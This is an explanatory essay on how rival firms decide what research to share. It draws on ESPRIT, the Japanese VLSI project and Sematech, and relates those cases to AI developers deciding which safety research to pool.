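# Drawing the line between precompetitive and competitive research among rival firms

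## What does "precompetitive" research mean?

Precompetitive research is work that rival firms are willing to do together, or to share, because it does not decide which of them wins customers. Proprietary research is work whose results a firm keeps to itself to gain an advantage over rivals. Most technical industries do both, and telling them apart is hard.

In chipmaking, wafer size is clearly precompetitive and process recipes are clearly competitive. Wafers are the thin discs of silicon on which chipmakers build their circuits, and the makers of advanced chips all use one size, 300 millimetres across. They agreed on it with each other and with their machinery suppliers, because a machine built for one diameter cannot simply take another. Phone buyers don't know or care what size of wafer their processor came from. A process recipe specifies the order of the hundreds of steps used to make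 a given chip and the exact settings for them, such as temperatures, gas mixtures and exposure times. Two firms can buy identical machines and get very different results, largely because their recipes differ, and chipmakers keep those recipes secret.

Since the 1970s chipmakers have set up research consortia, through which separate firms jointly fund and carry out research while still competing in the market. The members of each consortium have had to decide which work to pool. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, now face a similar choice about research into making those models safe. The word "precompetitive" is of limited help in making that choice, because officials have used it in several inconsistent senses since it entered European policy in the early 1980s.

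### Where the word came from

In late 1981 Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, called in the directors of Europe's twelve largest information technology companies, which were losing ground to American and Japanese firms. He offered to find the money for a major programme if they would agree to work together. *High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992), which draws partly on interviews with the people involved, includes one executive's account of a day at his company's offices when each firm took a room and executives went from room to room, working in pairs to find projects on which they could co-operate. Those projects went into the pilot phase of ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology.

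The European Commission's proposal of August 1982 confined ESPRIT to "pre-competitive technology". Sandholtz gives three reasons. The Commission thought that European firms had neglected long-term research while hurrying to catch up with others. The Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding treaty, did not provide for the Commission to run industrial policy, so appearing to back particular firms in the market would have caused political and constitutional trouble. And companies would not want to share technology that they were about to sell. Only the last reason concerns rivalry between firms. The term was also useful to lawyers and budget officials, which may help explain why the Commission deliberately left its boundary vague. A Commission official told Sandholtz that the best definition he had heard was "Anything two companies are willing to do together." It is circular, but it fairly describes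 what those executives were doing as they went from room to room.

The law that established ESPRIT was firmer, confining precompetitive research to work whose commercial possibilities lay five to ten years away. Participants' work was not always that far from commercial use. One pilot project, which predated the law, had four years to develop production-ready four-layer metal wiring for chips. Sandholtz judged that ESPRIT included technologies with important commercial uses in the short and medium term. Still, when the Council of the European Communities (1988) considered the programme's second phase, it noted a review board's advice to keep the emphasis on precompetitive work.

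The term soon spread from the Continent to Britain. In October 1984 a British minister, Geoffrey Pattie, told the House of Commons (1984) about his department's support for "precompetitive collaborative R&D", of which the largest example was the Alvey programme for advanced information technology. A year later Lord Kings Norton told the House of Lords (1985) that ESPRIT's projects were basic enough that commercial competition did not strain the teams. Lord Bruce of Donington was unconvinced. He had always thought competition the lifeblood of the economy, yet here were firms co-operating until a starter's pistol went off and they were suddenly in a different world. His objection had some force, because the committee whose report the Lords were debating hoped that successful precompetitive collaboration would lead to joint product development and manufacture, in which case the firms might never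 start competing. Bruce did see one justification for the idea, since senior engineers, he argued, change employers so often that firms can hardly keep their research secret anyway.

### How governments drew the line

The US *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* dealt with much the same kind of research without using the word "precompetitive". Rivals who did research together risked antitrust lawsuits, and the Act reduced that risk for any "joint research and development venture". Courts then had to weigh a venture's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the partners had notified the government, a successful plaintiff could recover only actual damages, not the triple damages usual in antitrust cases.

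Congress defined the protected work broadly, to include theoretical analysis, basic engineering techniques, the experimental production and testing of prototypes, equipment, materials and processes, and the exchange of research information. The definition excluded joint production and marketing of products, and any exchange of information on costs, prices or sales that the research did not reasonably require. The label "precompetitive" came from readers of the Act. *The Role of R&D Consortia in Technology Development* (Kumar and Magun, 1995), a study for the Canadian government, describes the Act as allowing rivals to form consortia for precompetitive research. It also records that Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*. The legal boundary had moved within nine years, for reasons other than a change in the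 research.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) were concerned instead with government aid to industry. Their 1994 *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* set the share of a firm's research costs that a government could pay before other countries could take action against the subsidy. The limit was 75 per cent for "industrial research", a planned search for new knowledge that might prove useful in products. It was 50 per cent for "pre-competitive development activity", the translation of such findings into a plan, blueprint or design, up to a first prototype that could not be used commercially. This second category included pilot projects that could not be converted to commercial use, but excluded routine changes to existing products and production lines, even if they were improvements.

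That clause has since lapsed, but it shows how much the word's meaning had changed. ESPRIT's lawmakers used "precompetitive" for work five to ten years from the market, while the trade negotiators used it for the stage after industrial research, the last one before a product. Much of what ESPRIT's founders had in mind would have counted as "industrial research" under the treaty.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, paid part of the cost of risky industrial research through its Advanced Technology Program. Congress created the program in 1988 and, according to NIST, investment began in 1990. NIST's rules, *Advanced Technology Program* (1994), limited support to "pre-competitive generic technologies", which had a wide range of possible uses and could underlie many later products.

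When potential competitors submitted a joint proposal, NIST accepted their willingness to commit significant resources as evidence that the research was precompetitive. This evidence is sensible but weak, because firms join consortia for mixed reasons. One reason, recorded by the National Academies in *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992), is to monitor what rivals can do. A firm with that motive might gladly pay to join its competitors in the research that matters most to competition. By the 2014 edition, NIST's rules no longer defined "generic" or "precompetitive" technology. Reviewers could instead turn away proposals for product development in favour of high-risk research, a test of technical uncertainty that does not mention competition.

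### Distance from the product, or help to a rival

These officials mostly judged research by its distance from a product, measured in years, in stages of development, or by whether anyone could sell the prototype. A firm deciding what to share asks what a rival could do with the result. The two tests often agree, since research on a distant problem tends to give nobody an immediate edge. But they can also disagree, because early research can sometimes help a rival and work close to a product may not.

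Some work is close to the product and still harmless to share. Wafer diameter affects every chip a factory makes, and chipmakers benefit when it is known. The same is true of an agreed way to measure the width of a line on a wafer, or the shape of the box that carries wafers between machines. But Kumar and Magun classify standard-setting consortia separately from precompetitive ones, because firms sometimes form a standard-setting consortium to challenge a dominant competitor's standard.

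Other work is valuable even though it is years from any product. If a chipmaker spends two years learning that a promising new material ruins the transistors beneath it, a rival that hears the result saves two years. ESPRIT's planners faced a version of this problem. Once their employers had authorised them to speak openly, the engineers on the planning panels talked so freely that André Danzin, an adviser to the Commission, compared it to an "intellectual striptease". Some executives began to worry about what they might be giving away.

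Research that is far enough from the market for rivals to share safely may not be worth a membership fee. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American consortium founded in 1982, planned its projects over six to ten years, close to the range that ESPRIT's lawmakers chose. The National Academies found that some member companies grew concerned at how little of the work they could turn into commercial technology, and the consortium took on more short-term projects. Kumar and Magun heard that Canadian firms were less interested in American consortia partly because the research was too advanced to become products quickly.

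Firms may also decline to share research information even when the law allows it. *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), an Institute of Medicine workshop report, includes an example from William Spencer, a former head of Sematech, the American chipmaking consortium founded in 1987. He described how one member company told an engineer it sent there to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." Congress had already eased the legal risk of exchanging research information, but the company applied its own test of what to share.

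A more recent definition is closer to how firms think. *Pre-Competitive R&D Consortia* (2023), an American Compass brief arguing for public funding of such consortia, describes competitors who work together on a common technology platform, share the resulting intellectual property and then compete with different products built on the platform. This works well when the platform can be separated from the product. In chipmaking the two can be only partly separated, because how a firm manufactures is a large part of what it sells.

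### How a chip is made

**Design** comes first. Engineers lay out a circuit of up to billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring between them. Some companies only design chips and pay others to manufacture them. The design determines what the chip can do, so it is the part customers choose most directly.

Making chips takes materials, such as wafers, light-sensitive coatings, gases and metals, and tools, which are machines that can cost many millions of dollars each. Chipmakers buy most of both from specialist suppliers, which usually sell to several competing chipmakers. An improvement in a standard tool therefore tends to reach rivals too.

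In the factory, a wafer repeatedly goes through a cycle of operations. One machine lays down a thin film. Another adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine projects part of the circuit's pattern onto it. Etching then removes material where the pattern has left it exposed. Other operations implant atoms that alter the silicon's electrical behaviour, polish the surface flat or add metal wiring. Engineers can study each of these **process steps** on its own, for instance how to etch a deep, narrow hole with straight walls. Between steps, instruments check widths, thicknesses and alignment. This is **metrology**, the science and instruments of measurement. The National Academies listed Sematech's main areas of technology development as manufacturing processes, lithography, metallisation (the metal wiring) and metrology.

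The steps in the **full recipe** interfere with one another, so it isn't enough for each to work well alone. Heat from a late step can spoil a film made much earlier, and changing one etch may require changes to several operations around it. Engineers find many of these interactions by trial, and much of what they learn is know-how, practical knowledge that people seldom write down.

**Yield** is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and firms guard it because a small improvement in the process can greatly reduce the cost of each working chip. If a chip must survive *n* independent steps and has probability *p* of surviving each, the yield is *p* to the power *n*. With 1,000 steps and a 99.9 per cent chance at each, about 37 per cent of the chips work. If the chance rises to 99.99 per cent, about 90 per cent work. The wafer costs roughly the same to process either way, so the factory with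 the higher yield makes each working chip for around two-fifths of the cost. Buyers never see the yield, but it limits how low a price the chipmaker can afford to charge. Much yield work consists of small adjustments to a running production line, a kind of improvement that the WTO's negotiators left out of precompetitive development.

### How a frontier AI model is made

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In **pretraining**, a program runs through enormous quantities of text, code and often images, adjusting the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer chooses the network's structure, the mixture of data and the training settings, guided by many smaller trials, and these choices are the closest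 thing in AI to a process recipe. But the finished weights are a computer file, so a rival that stole them would have the model, whereas one that stole a chip recipe would still need a factory and people who could make the recipe work.

A pretrained network can continue a passage of text, but it needs **later training** to become a good assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, on judgements of its own answers by people or other models, and through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Some of this work is capabilities research, which enables models to do more or to work more efficiently, and some is alignment training, which shapes a model's aims and conduct rather than its raw ability. The methods overlap heavily, and developers may pursue both purposes in the same training run.

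An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as how well it repairs software or whether it would help someone make a weapon. Evaluation plays roughly the role that metrology plays in a chip factory, but a model does not always show its full ability. The score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring that ability out.

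**Interpretability** research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A researcher may look for a pattern of activity that seems to represent a concept, then alter it and see whether the model's answers change as expected. The nearest equivalent in chipmaking is probably failure analysis, in which engineers cut open a faulty chip to find out why it failed. Most interpretability work needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders usually study models whose weights are public.

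**Safeguards** are the protections around a model in use, including filters that check requests and answers, monitoring of accounts for misuse, and limits on who may use the riskiest abilities.

Distance from the product is a poor guide to which AI research is precompetitive. A new way of building transistors can take a decade to get from the laboratory to the factory, but an AI company can put a training discovery into a released model within months. Under ESPRIT's five-to-ten-year rule, almost nothing AI companies do, including safety research, would count as precompetitive. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the WTO's unsellable first prototype, since a newly trained model may need little more than testing and safeguards before customers can use it. The practical test for AI companies is the one chipmakers already applied, which is to ask what a competitor could do with the result.

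## How did the first chip consortia divide shared work from company work?

In 1975 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba had to decide what they could safely research together in one building. All five Japanese firms made both chips and computers. They competed fiercely with one another, and all of them worried about IBM. In *超LSI国家プロジェクト*, a Japanese study of the project that followed, Tani writes that someone anonymously sent officials and company heads 40 to 50 pages on IBM's plans in the spring of 1974. According to the document, IBM would soon put chips holding about a million bits into its computers. The information had leaked from an antitrust case in which IBM had to explain its strategy.

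Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored a project from 1976 to 1980 to develop this next generation of chips, known as very large scale integration (VLSI). The project's new feature was a joint laboratory where engineers from all five firms worked together. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), which draws on interviews and the project's records, traces the idea for the laboratory to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, who thought Japan had too many computer makers to stand up to IBM. The firms had not asked for a joint laboratory. They wanted subsidies they could spend as they liked, but accepted the laboratory to get the money.

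### The rule: basic and common

Yasuo Tarui, a semiconductor researcher at MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, chaired the committee that divided up the topics and then directed the joint laboratory. In his memoir, *超ＬＳＩ共同研究所の思い出とその後の歩み* (2020), Tarui recalls that know-how was the biggest obstacle, because the more advanced firms feared losing theirs. Their managers suggested buying expensive imported machines and meeting now and then to evaluate them, but Tarui doubted that this was research. According to Okuyama's history of semiconductors, *半導体の歴史* (2011), the firms held back because they were guarding machines they had built themselves as well as their recipes, and because many managers cared more about not losing to a Japanese rival than about catching IBM.

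Tarui ended the deadlock by proposing that the joint laboratory take only work that was both "basic" and "common". Engineers had little need to bring their firms' existing know-how to basic work, and every firm had a reason to want the results of common work. Both conditions were necessary because a basic topic might have helped only one firm, and a common problem close to production would have required the firms to reveal their recipes.

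Some executives were more willing to share know-how than the managers under them. At the project's launch party in May 1976, NEC's president, Koji Kobayashi, told Tarui that NEC would share its know-how. Tarui thought that repeating the remark would embarrass both Kobayashi and his department heads, so he told nobody for ten years.

Even with the rule, the firms spent about a year choosing topics. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the project, said that the firms did not try to hide their hostility or their selfish aims, and that the result "looked like a quarrel." "Common" research covered only what the five firms had in common. Oki Electric, a sixth computer maker, was in financial trouble and lost its place, and the project left out consumer electronics companies such as Sony and Sharp, although they too used chips.

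### Which topics went where

The joint laboratory had about 100 researchers in six teams. The project also paid for two company-side laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric and the other for NEC and Toshiba. These were formally joint ventures too, but Sakakibara found that their staff stayed scattered among the firms and exchanged little information. The table combines Tarui's account of how the committee divided the topics with Sakakibara's list of the teams.

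| Field | Team leaders came from | Joint laboratory | Company laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography (three teams) | Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba | All of it | None |
| Silicon crystals | Electrotechnical Laboratory | All of it | None |
| Process steps | Mitsubishi Electric | Basic work and new equipment | Applied work |
| Testing and devices | NEC | Basic work and new equipment | Applied work |
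| Chip design | No team | None | All of it |

The joint laboratory did no design work because design was closest to the product, and Tarui says the manufacturers later thanked him for this.

Half of the teams worked on lithography. Many engineers expected that light could not print the fine lines VLSI would need, and that chipmakers would have to draw them with an electron beam. Each of the three teams built a different kind of electron-beam machine, starting from what its leader's firm already knew. The Hitachi-led team adapted the electron source from Hitachi's microscopes. The Fujitsu-led team shaped its beam into rectangles of varying size, an idea for which Fujitsu and a research institute had already sought a patent. The Toshiba-led team improved on a machine that Toshiba had finished only months before the laboratory opened.

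Despite the rule, this work did depend on private know-how, but the know-how was about building a tool, and a firm could share that without revealing how it made its own chips. Most members of each lithography team came from the leader's firm, so that the team could draw on that firm's skills. Tarui says he then added two engineers from each firm that led none of the three teams, so that all the firms would learn about every machine. Okuyama says instead that the outsiders came from the other two firms that led teams. Tarui's version fits the purpose better, because under Okuyama's, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC would have had nobody on any lithography team.

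**Crystal** research covered the wafers themselves. Finer circuits are more vulnerable to flaws in the silicon, and a warped wafer puts part of the pattern out of focus. According to Okuyama, the joint laboratory collected the five firms' requirements, ordered wafers from suppliers, examined them and reported back, but did not grow crystals itself. The suppliers learned what all five customers wanted and could make one kind of wafer for all of them. The firms were using **horizontal cooperation**, joint work among firms that sell competing products, to support **vertical cooperation**, joint work between firms and their suppliers.

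For **process steps, testing and devices**, the joint laboratory did only the work needed to support its lithography and crystal research, plus some equipment development. *Basic Technology for VLSI (Part II)* (Tarui, 1980) lists its projects, including a machine for etching with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The testing and devices team also wrote software for a problem that affected anyone who used electron beams. Electrons scatter when they hit the coating on a wafer, so nearby shapes blur into each other. An engineer from NEC and another from Mitsubishi Electric worked out how to correct the pattern in advance. Chipmakers later made similar corrections when printing with light.

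### Engineers on loan from rivals

The firms argued for half a year about where to put the laboratory before settling on a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, notes that the wing had its own entrance and dining room, so that NEC would not benefit from being so close. The researchers were unfriendly to one another at first.

Tarui directed the research and Nebashi looked after the people. Nebashi said his method was "to drink with them as frequently as I could", which participants called "management by whisky". On Saturdays he turned the executive office and reception room into a bar, although NEC banned alcohol on the site, and he used these evenings to hear complaints and try to settle them.

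Other arrangements probably mattered as much. The teams opened all their rooms to one another on Saturdays. Once or twice a month, about 40 researchers met to discuss recent results, and written reports circulated inside the laboratory. The managers also chose some problems because they involved every team. Warped wafers, for example, affected the people who designed lithography machines, those who heated the wafers and those who built test devices. Each firm kept evaluating the engineers it had lent. This spared the managers some paperwork, and Nebashi hoped it would keep researchers from feeling cut off from the companies they would return to. Sakakibara thinks it also let them talk more frankly, because nobody in the laboratory was grading them.

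By the end, he reports, the firms divided up the laboratory's expensive equipment without a dispute, and former members set up an alumni association. The patent record suggests more limited cooperation. Researchers from different companies made 16 per cent of the inventions for which the project sought patents, while 58 per cent had a single applicant. Most of the inventions came from one company's staff or from one person. Tarui considered 16 per cent a significant level of interaction, and it probably was for firms that had begun by quarrelling over the laboratory's address.

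The laboratory was less open to outsiders. Canon and Nikon were paid for the equipment they supplied but did not see the research results or join the discussions, which Sigurdson describes as deliberate policy. In 1977 the organisers of a major electronics conference in Washington asked Tarui to speak about the laboratory. He wanted to accept, partly to calm American suspicion of the project. He argued that the joint laboratory shielded the practical research in the company laboratories, so he could describe the shared work without revealing how anyone would make a VLSI chip. The project's management refused, and he spoke instead about research that Japanese scientists had already published. After American chipmakers complained, MITI announced in January 1980 that they could license the project's patents.

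### How much stayed inside the firms

Most of the project's money was spent outside the joint laboratory that made it famous. Sakakibara puts total spending at about 70 billion yen, or 288 million dollars, of which the government provided 30 billion yen as interest-free loans. METI, MITI's successor, gives similar figures of 73 billion and 29 billion yen. *"Hybrid" Organizations*, a National Academies chapter, puts the government's share at 60 per cent, which neither set of figures supports. Tarui told Nebashi that the joint laboratory's budget was a little over a tenth of the total, which would be somewhat more than 7 billion yen. Tarui had a reason to understate the laboratory's share, because he was trying to show how little he could reveal, but the National Academies chapter also reports that most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories.

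On the revisionist view of the project, the five firms mostly did separate research with public help, alongside a small shared programme. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) refers readers to Martin Fransman's 1992 book *The Market and Beyond* for this view. Each firm kept the work that decided who sold the most memory chips, such as designing them, fitting the process steps together and raising yields. The joint laboratory still produced about half of the project's more than 1,000 patent applications, an impressive share for a tenth of the money. But patents are a poor measure of what the company laboratories learned, because firms often keep process know-how secret instead of patenting it.

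Some company insiders go further, telling Sigurdson that the project helped only Japan's equipment makers, that the researchers in the joint laboratory had little support from their firms' business departments, and that the project neglected software and microprocessors. The equipment makers clearly gained. Light turned out to print much finer lines than the planners had expected, so chipmakers did not need electron beams to pattern wafers in volume. But the electron-beam machines found a lasting market in making masks, the master patterns through which lithography machines shine light. Tarui says one descendant of the project's designs now has 70 to 80 per cent of the world market for mask-writing machines.

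How much the project helped the five firms is less clear. Japan's state telephone company, NTT, was running its own chip projects at the same time, and Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, note that these also helped Japan catch up with American chipmakers. The benefits may also have been uneven. Samuels (1987), in *Research Collaboration in Japan*, quotes one participant: "The weakest gained the most". If so, the stronger firms were right to worry about their know-how and to keep the commercially decisive work in-house.

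### Two American designs

American firms watched the project closely, and it helped to inspire Sematech in 1987. They had already set up two other consortia in 1982, which kept shared and private work apart in different ways.

The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) kept shared work separate from company work by paying universities to do research and doing none itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, created it because the industry thought university silicon research had become too small. Members paid fees that rose with their chip sales, helped choose the topics and lent engineers to advise the professors. They could use the resulting patents royalty-free and had early contact with graduate students they might hire.

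A firm that joined SRC could keep its process recipes private and did not have to put its engineers in a laboratory with a rival's. But it could not expect the shared research to stay secret, because professors publish and students go to work for whichever company hires them. That is a small loss if the research is basic enough. However, Samuels cites a 1972 study of British research associations, which found that firms were least keen to co-operate on the work closest to a product and the work furthest from one. SRC could offer its members trained people as well as findings, so even a project without useful results might supply a good engineer.

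The **Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation** (MCC) did its research in its own laboratories in Austin, Texas. According to the research blog Nintil, William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data Corporation, founded MCC, bringing together executives from leading American firms to respond to Japan. It began with four programmes: software, computer architecture, computer-aided chip design, and packaging (enclosing chips and connecting them to one another). A company bought a share in MCC, then paid to join one or more programmes, and received the results of only those programmes. The companies that funded a programme had exclusive use of its technology for three years before MCC could license it to others.

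Samuels writes that partners must agree where generic technology ends and proprietary knowledge begins. The Japanese firms had taken a year to settle that question, but MCC's members did not need a single answer. Only the companies in a given programme had to agree, and a company that thought a subject too sensitive could stay out of that programme and still join another. Firms that wanted software tools for designing chips could work on them together, although Tarui's committee had kept all design work out of the joint laboratory.

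At MCC, different groups of companies paid for different research programs and had first claim on the results, which created barriers inside the consortium. A discovery in packaging might have helped the computer architecture researchers, but it went first to the companies that had funded the packaging work. In Kawasaki all five firms had paid for everything, so managers could put a problem like warped wafers in front of all six teams. MCC also hired many of its researchers directly instead of borrowing them from members. These researchers had no home company's interests to protect, but they also wouldn't be returning to a member with what they had learned, so members had to find other ways to get the results into their own laboratories.

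## Why did Sematech stop trying to share process recipes?

In 1987 the fourteen American companies that founded Sematech agreed to develop complete manufacturing processes together in one factory and take the results back to their own plants. Japanese firms had mostly kept this work in their own laboratories. By 1989 Sematech was abandoning the plan because its members would not give one another their recipes and could not all have used them. The members were also all losing the American suppliers they depended on, so by 1991 about half of the consortium's budget was going to outside research, most of it at companies that made chipmaking machines and materials.

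### A factory for fourteen companies

*The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for SEMATECH* (Webre, 1987) described the plan to Congress, which was deciding whether to fund part of it. Sematech would do research on advanced manufacturing, prove the results on a pilot production line, and then adapt the techniques so that members could use them for many kinds of chip. Members would keep full-scale production in their own factories. The technology would eventually reach everyone, so members were paying to get it earlier.

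Webre, an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, thought there was a reasonable case for public money. Rivals may soon adopt a chipmaker's better manufacturing method, so each firm prefers to spend on new designs, which are easier to protect. He estimated that chipmakers spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on manufacturing research and their toolmakers another $500 million. The $250 million a year then planned for Sematech would have raised the total by about a third.

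Sematech's budget was about 200 million dollars a year. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the consortium annually. According to its report *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), the members had to provide at least half of the budget, and the Department of Defense gave 100 million dollars a year because American weapons depended on advanced chips. The department's research agency, DARPA, oversaw the grant.

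The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) divided Sematech's members into "merchant" firms, which made chips mainly to sell, and "captive" firms, which made chips mainly for their own products. Intel was a merchant firm, and the computer maker Digital Equipment was a captive one.

Sematech planned to begin by making chips with features 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, the level of technology at the time, then match the Japanese at 0.5 microns and overtake them at 0.35. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), the founders intended to spend more than 80 per cent of the money in-house, mostly on building and running a factory in Austin, Texas.

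Engineers cannot tell whether an etching machine is good enough for production until they have run it on wafers that have already been through the earlier steps, so Sematech needed a complete recipe before it could improve such a machine. Its members AT&T and IBM each contributed a recipe. AT&T's was for a 64-kilobit SRAM, a fast type of memory chip, and IBM's was for a 4-megabit DRAM, a denser type that computers use for their main memory. Both companies also lent engineers to get the processes running, and AT&T sent partly finished wafers so that Sematech's new factory could start before all its machines were ready.

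These gifts caused an argument. The kind of chip a company makes largely determines its equipment and how it organises production, so picking one process would have tied the factory to one member's way of working. Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, recounts that Charlie Sporck, head of National Semiconductor and one of Sematech's main promoters, settled the matter in January 1988 by announcing that the factory would run both processes. This avoided further conflict but cost more than running one.

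Sematech fitted out the factory in 32 weeks, about half the usual time. In March 1989, three days ahead of schedule, it finished its first SRAM wafers made entirely in Austin.

### A recipe that the other members could not have

Sematech's chief operating officer told GAO that the SRAM yields had shown the line could make 0.8-micron chips, but that raising the yields further would not help the members. AT&T regarded the process as proprietary, so Sematech could not share data on the sequence of steps with the other thirteen companies. Yield engineers learn which step is spoiling chips and how to adjust the steps around it, and a rival can do little with that knowledge without the recipe.

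Webre's argument that manufacturing research leaks easily is probably right for general methods, such as a better way to keep dust off wafers. But a complete recipe is long and hard to work out from the finished chip, and AT&T evidently thought it could still keep its recipe from competitors, even while their engineers worked in the building where Sematech was running it.

Members had worried about secrets from the start. Benzmiller writes that in the 1987 planning meetings, they feared their process knowledge would reach the other members and then, through those members' Japanese partners, Japan. Companies that made chips for weapons were also afraid of breaking military security rules. During this early period, one engineer's employer told her to lock her file cabinet. William Spencer recalls in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that the former competitors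 were generally wary at the time.

Benzmiller himself thinks the worry was "theatrical rather than substantive." Many members had worked with Japanese competitors for years, and some had already joined other American consortia, so they knew how to co-operate without giving everything away. GAO's 1992 report partly supports his view. It found that once members began to discuss their manufacturing problems, many discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets. But a company cannot find out that its secret is common knowledge until somebody reveals it, so some caution at the beginning made sense. AT&T's refusal also hurt the other members, because the company had contributed its technology, engineers and wafers but held back the data that would have made them useful.

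### Fourteen members with different needs

Even if AT&T had shared more freely, the problem would have remained, because the members wanted different things. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that some companies had at first expected Sematech to hand them the next generation of technology, while others had expected joint research on how to manufacture better.

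A 0.8-micron memory process disappointed the first group because chips at that level were already in production and critics were asking why Sematech was spending money on them. The second group found that the consortium could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, a problem Moore said Sematech had not foreseen. A fault that ruins one wafer in a thousand will rarely show up on a pilot line that makes a few hundred, but a large factory may lose money to such faults every week. Sematech could not easily become a large factory because its by-laws prohibited it from selling chips.

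Moore also blamed a lack of full-time leadership. Sematech had no chief executive until July 1988, when Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, took the job.

In February 1989 a board of senior engineers from the member companies recommended dropping half of the work on IBM's DRAM chip, and the directors agreed in April. Chipmaking has a front end, which builds the transistors in the silicon, and a back end, which adds the metal wiring above them. Sematech kept only the DRAM's back end, which its engineers used with the front end of AT&T's SRAM to try out thinner films and new metal layers for the 0.5-micron stage. Managers told GAO that they lacked the resources for everything in the earlier plans, that some of the tasks would not have benefited the members, and that the 0.8-micron work had always been meant to test processes and tools for the next stage.

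The change left Sematech with machines it no longer needed. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) lists some of them. Sematech bought a memory tester for $500,000 in May 1989 and sold it two years later for $105,000. It had also paid $1.5 million for a metal-coating machine, and recovered $610,000 by leasing and then selling it to IBM. Sematech had bought this kind of equipment because of IBM's recipe.

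In May 1989 Sematech reorganised its staff around individual projects. Its chief operating officer said it would put less emphasis on making wafers from beginning to end, because this duplicated what member companies did. Firms often share research to avoid duplicating one another's work, but Sematech's shared factory in Austin added to the duplication, because each member already had at least one production line and would have to keep it running regardless.

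Sematech did not give up on sharing recipes altogether. In the same month, it hired Hewlett-Packard to design new test devices for the 0.5-micron stage, and planned to give all members the process data from the work. It could promise this because it was paying for the devices itself, and no member's sales depended on keeping the process secret.

### The common problem with suppliers

By this time Sematech had a more urgent use for its money. According to GAO's 1992 report, an internal study in early 1989 found that members expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. Sematech concluded that many American toolmakers would not survive the loss of business.

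The decline was steepest in lithography. American companies' share of world lithography equipment sales fell from 71 per cent in 1983 to 29 per cent in 1988, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). Chipmakers feared becoming dependent on Japanese suppliers that had close ties to their Japanese competitors.

The American suppliers were in a poor position to recover on their own. Most had annual sales of less than 20 million dollars, and many made only one kind of machine. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress* described many of them as too small and short of cash to compete consistently. They also had trouble getting the performance data they needed to improve their machines. GAO interviewed executives from 31 suppliers in 1990, and 21 complained that American chipmakers did not share this data.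 Three said that their Japanese customers gave them better information.

Benzmiller writes that Obi Oberai, an IBM manager, interviewed Sematech's members about their suppliers and found that the members' production managers wanted reliable machines, while their purchasing managers, who controlled the money, wanted cheap ones. Chipmakers also asked for custom features under secrecy agreements, so a toolmaker might build several versions of one machine and be unable to tell any customer what it had learned from the others. Machines often arrived unfinished, and the supplier's engineers then spent months correcting them on the customer's production line. Sematech ran into the problem itself when it bought equipment for the Austin factory.

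All fourteen members had this problem and could work on it without exchanging recipes. Noyce told Congress in 1989 that the consortium was shifting its emphasis to equipment and materials suppliers because that work had become more critical than improving manufacturing methods, its original goal.

Sematech had moved from the horizontal cooperation among its members that it originally planned to vertical cooperation with suppliers. The members still had to decide together which machines to support and what those machines should do. But they were now cooperating as customers, and a customer can describe the machine it needs without explaining everything it plans to do with it.

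### When the change happened

Accounts of when Sematech stopped trying to share process recipes range from 1988 to 1990, partly because some go by when decisions were made and others by when spending changed. The earliest pressure came from DARPA. Before signing its agreement with Sematech in May 1988, DARPA obtained a commitment to spend at least 20 per cent of the budget on outside research. Noyce and his colleagues went further in the operating plan for 1989, written in late 1988, when they decided to contract out more of the research and to build only half of a planned area for testing new machines.

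Benzmiller dates the major shift to February 1989, when the members' engineers also cut back the DRAM work. GAO's 1992 report also gives 1989, the year of the supplier study and the reorganisation. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) dates the change in direction to "about 1990", and the budget figures it collects from earlier reports fit that date. Purchases of equipment for Sematech's own lines fell from 119 million dollars in 1989 to 45 million in 1990, and spending on projects with equipment makers grew from less than 30 million in 1989 to about 130 million in 1991.

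Sematech therefore decided to change course in 1989 and shifted its spending in 1990 and 1991. The size of the shift is less certain. In 1990 it planned to spend about 60 per cent of its budget outside the consortium. GAO later put the outside share for 1991 at 48 per cent, whereas the figures in Irwin and Klenow imply that equipment makers alone received about 56 per cent. Either share was far more than the founders had intended. By 1992 Sematech was using only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity, and GAO suggested that better planning might have produced a cheaper building, designed to test individual machines and processes instead of a whole production line.

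### The GCA steppers

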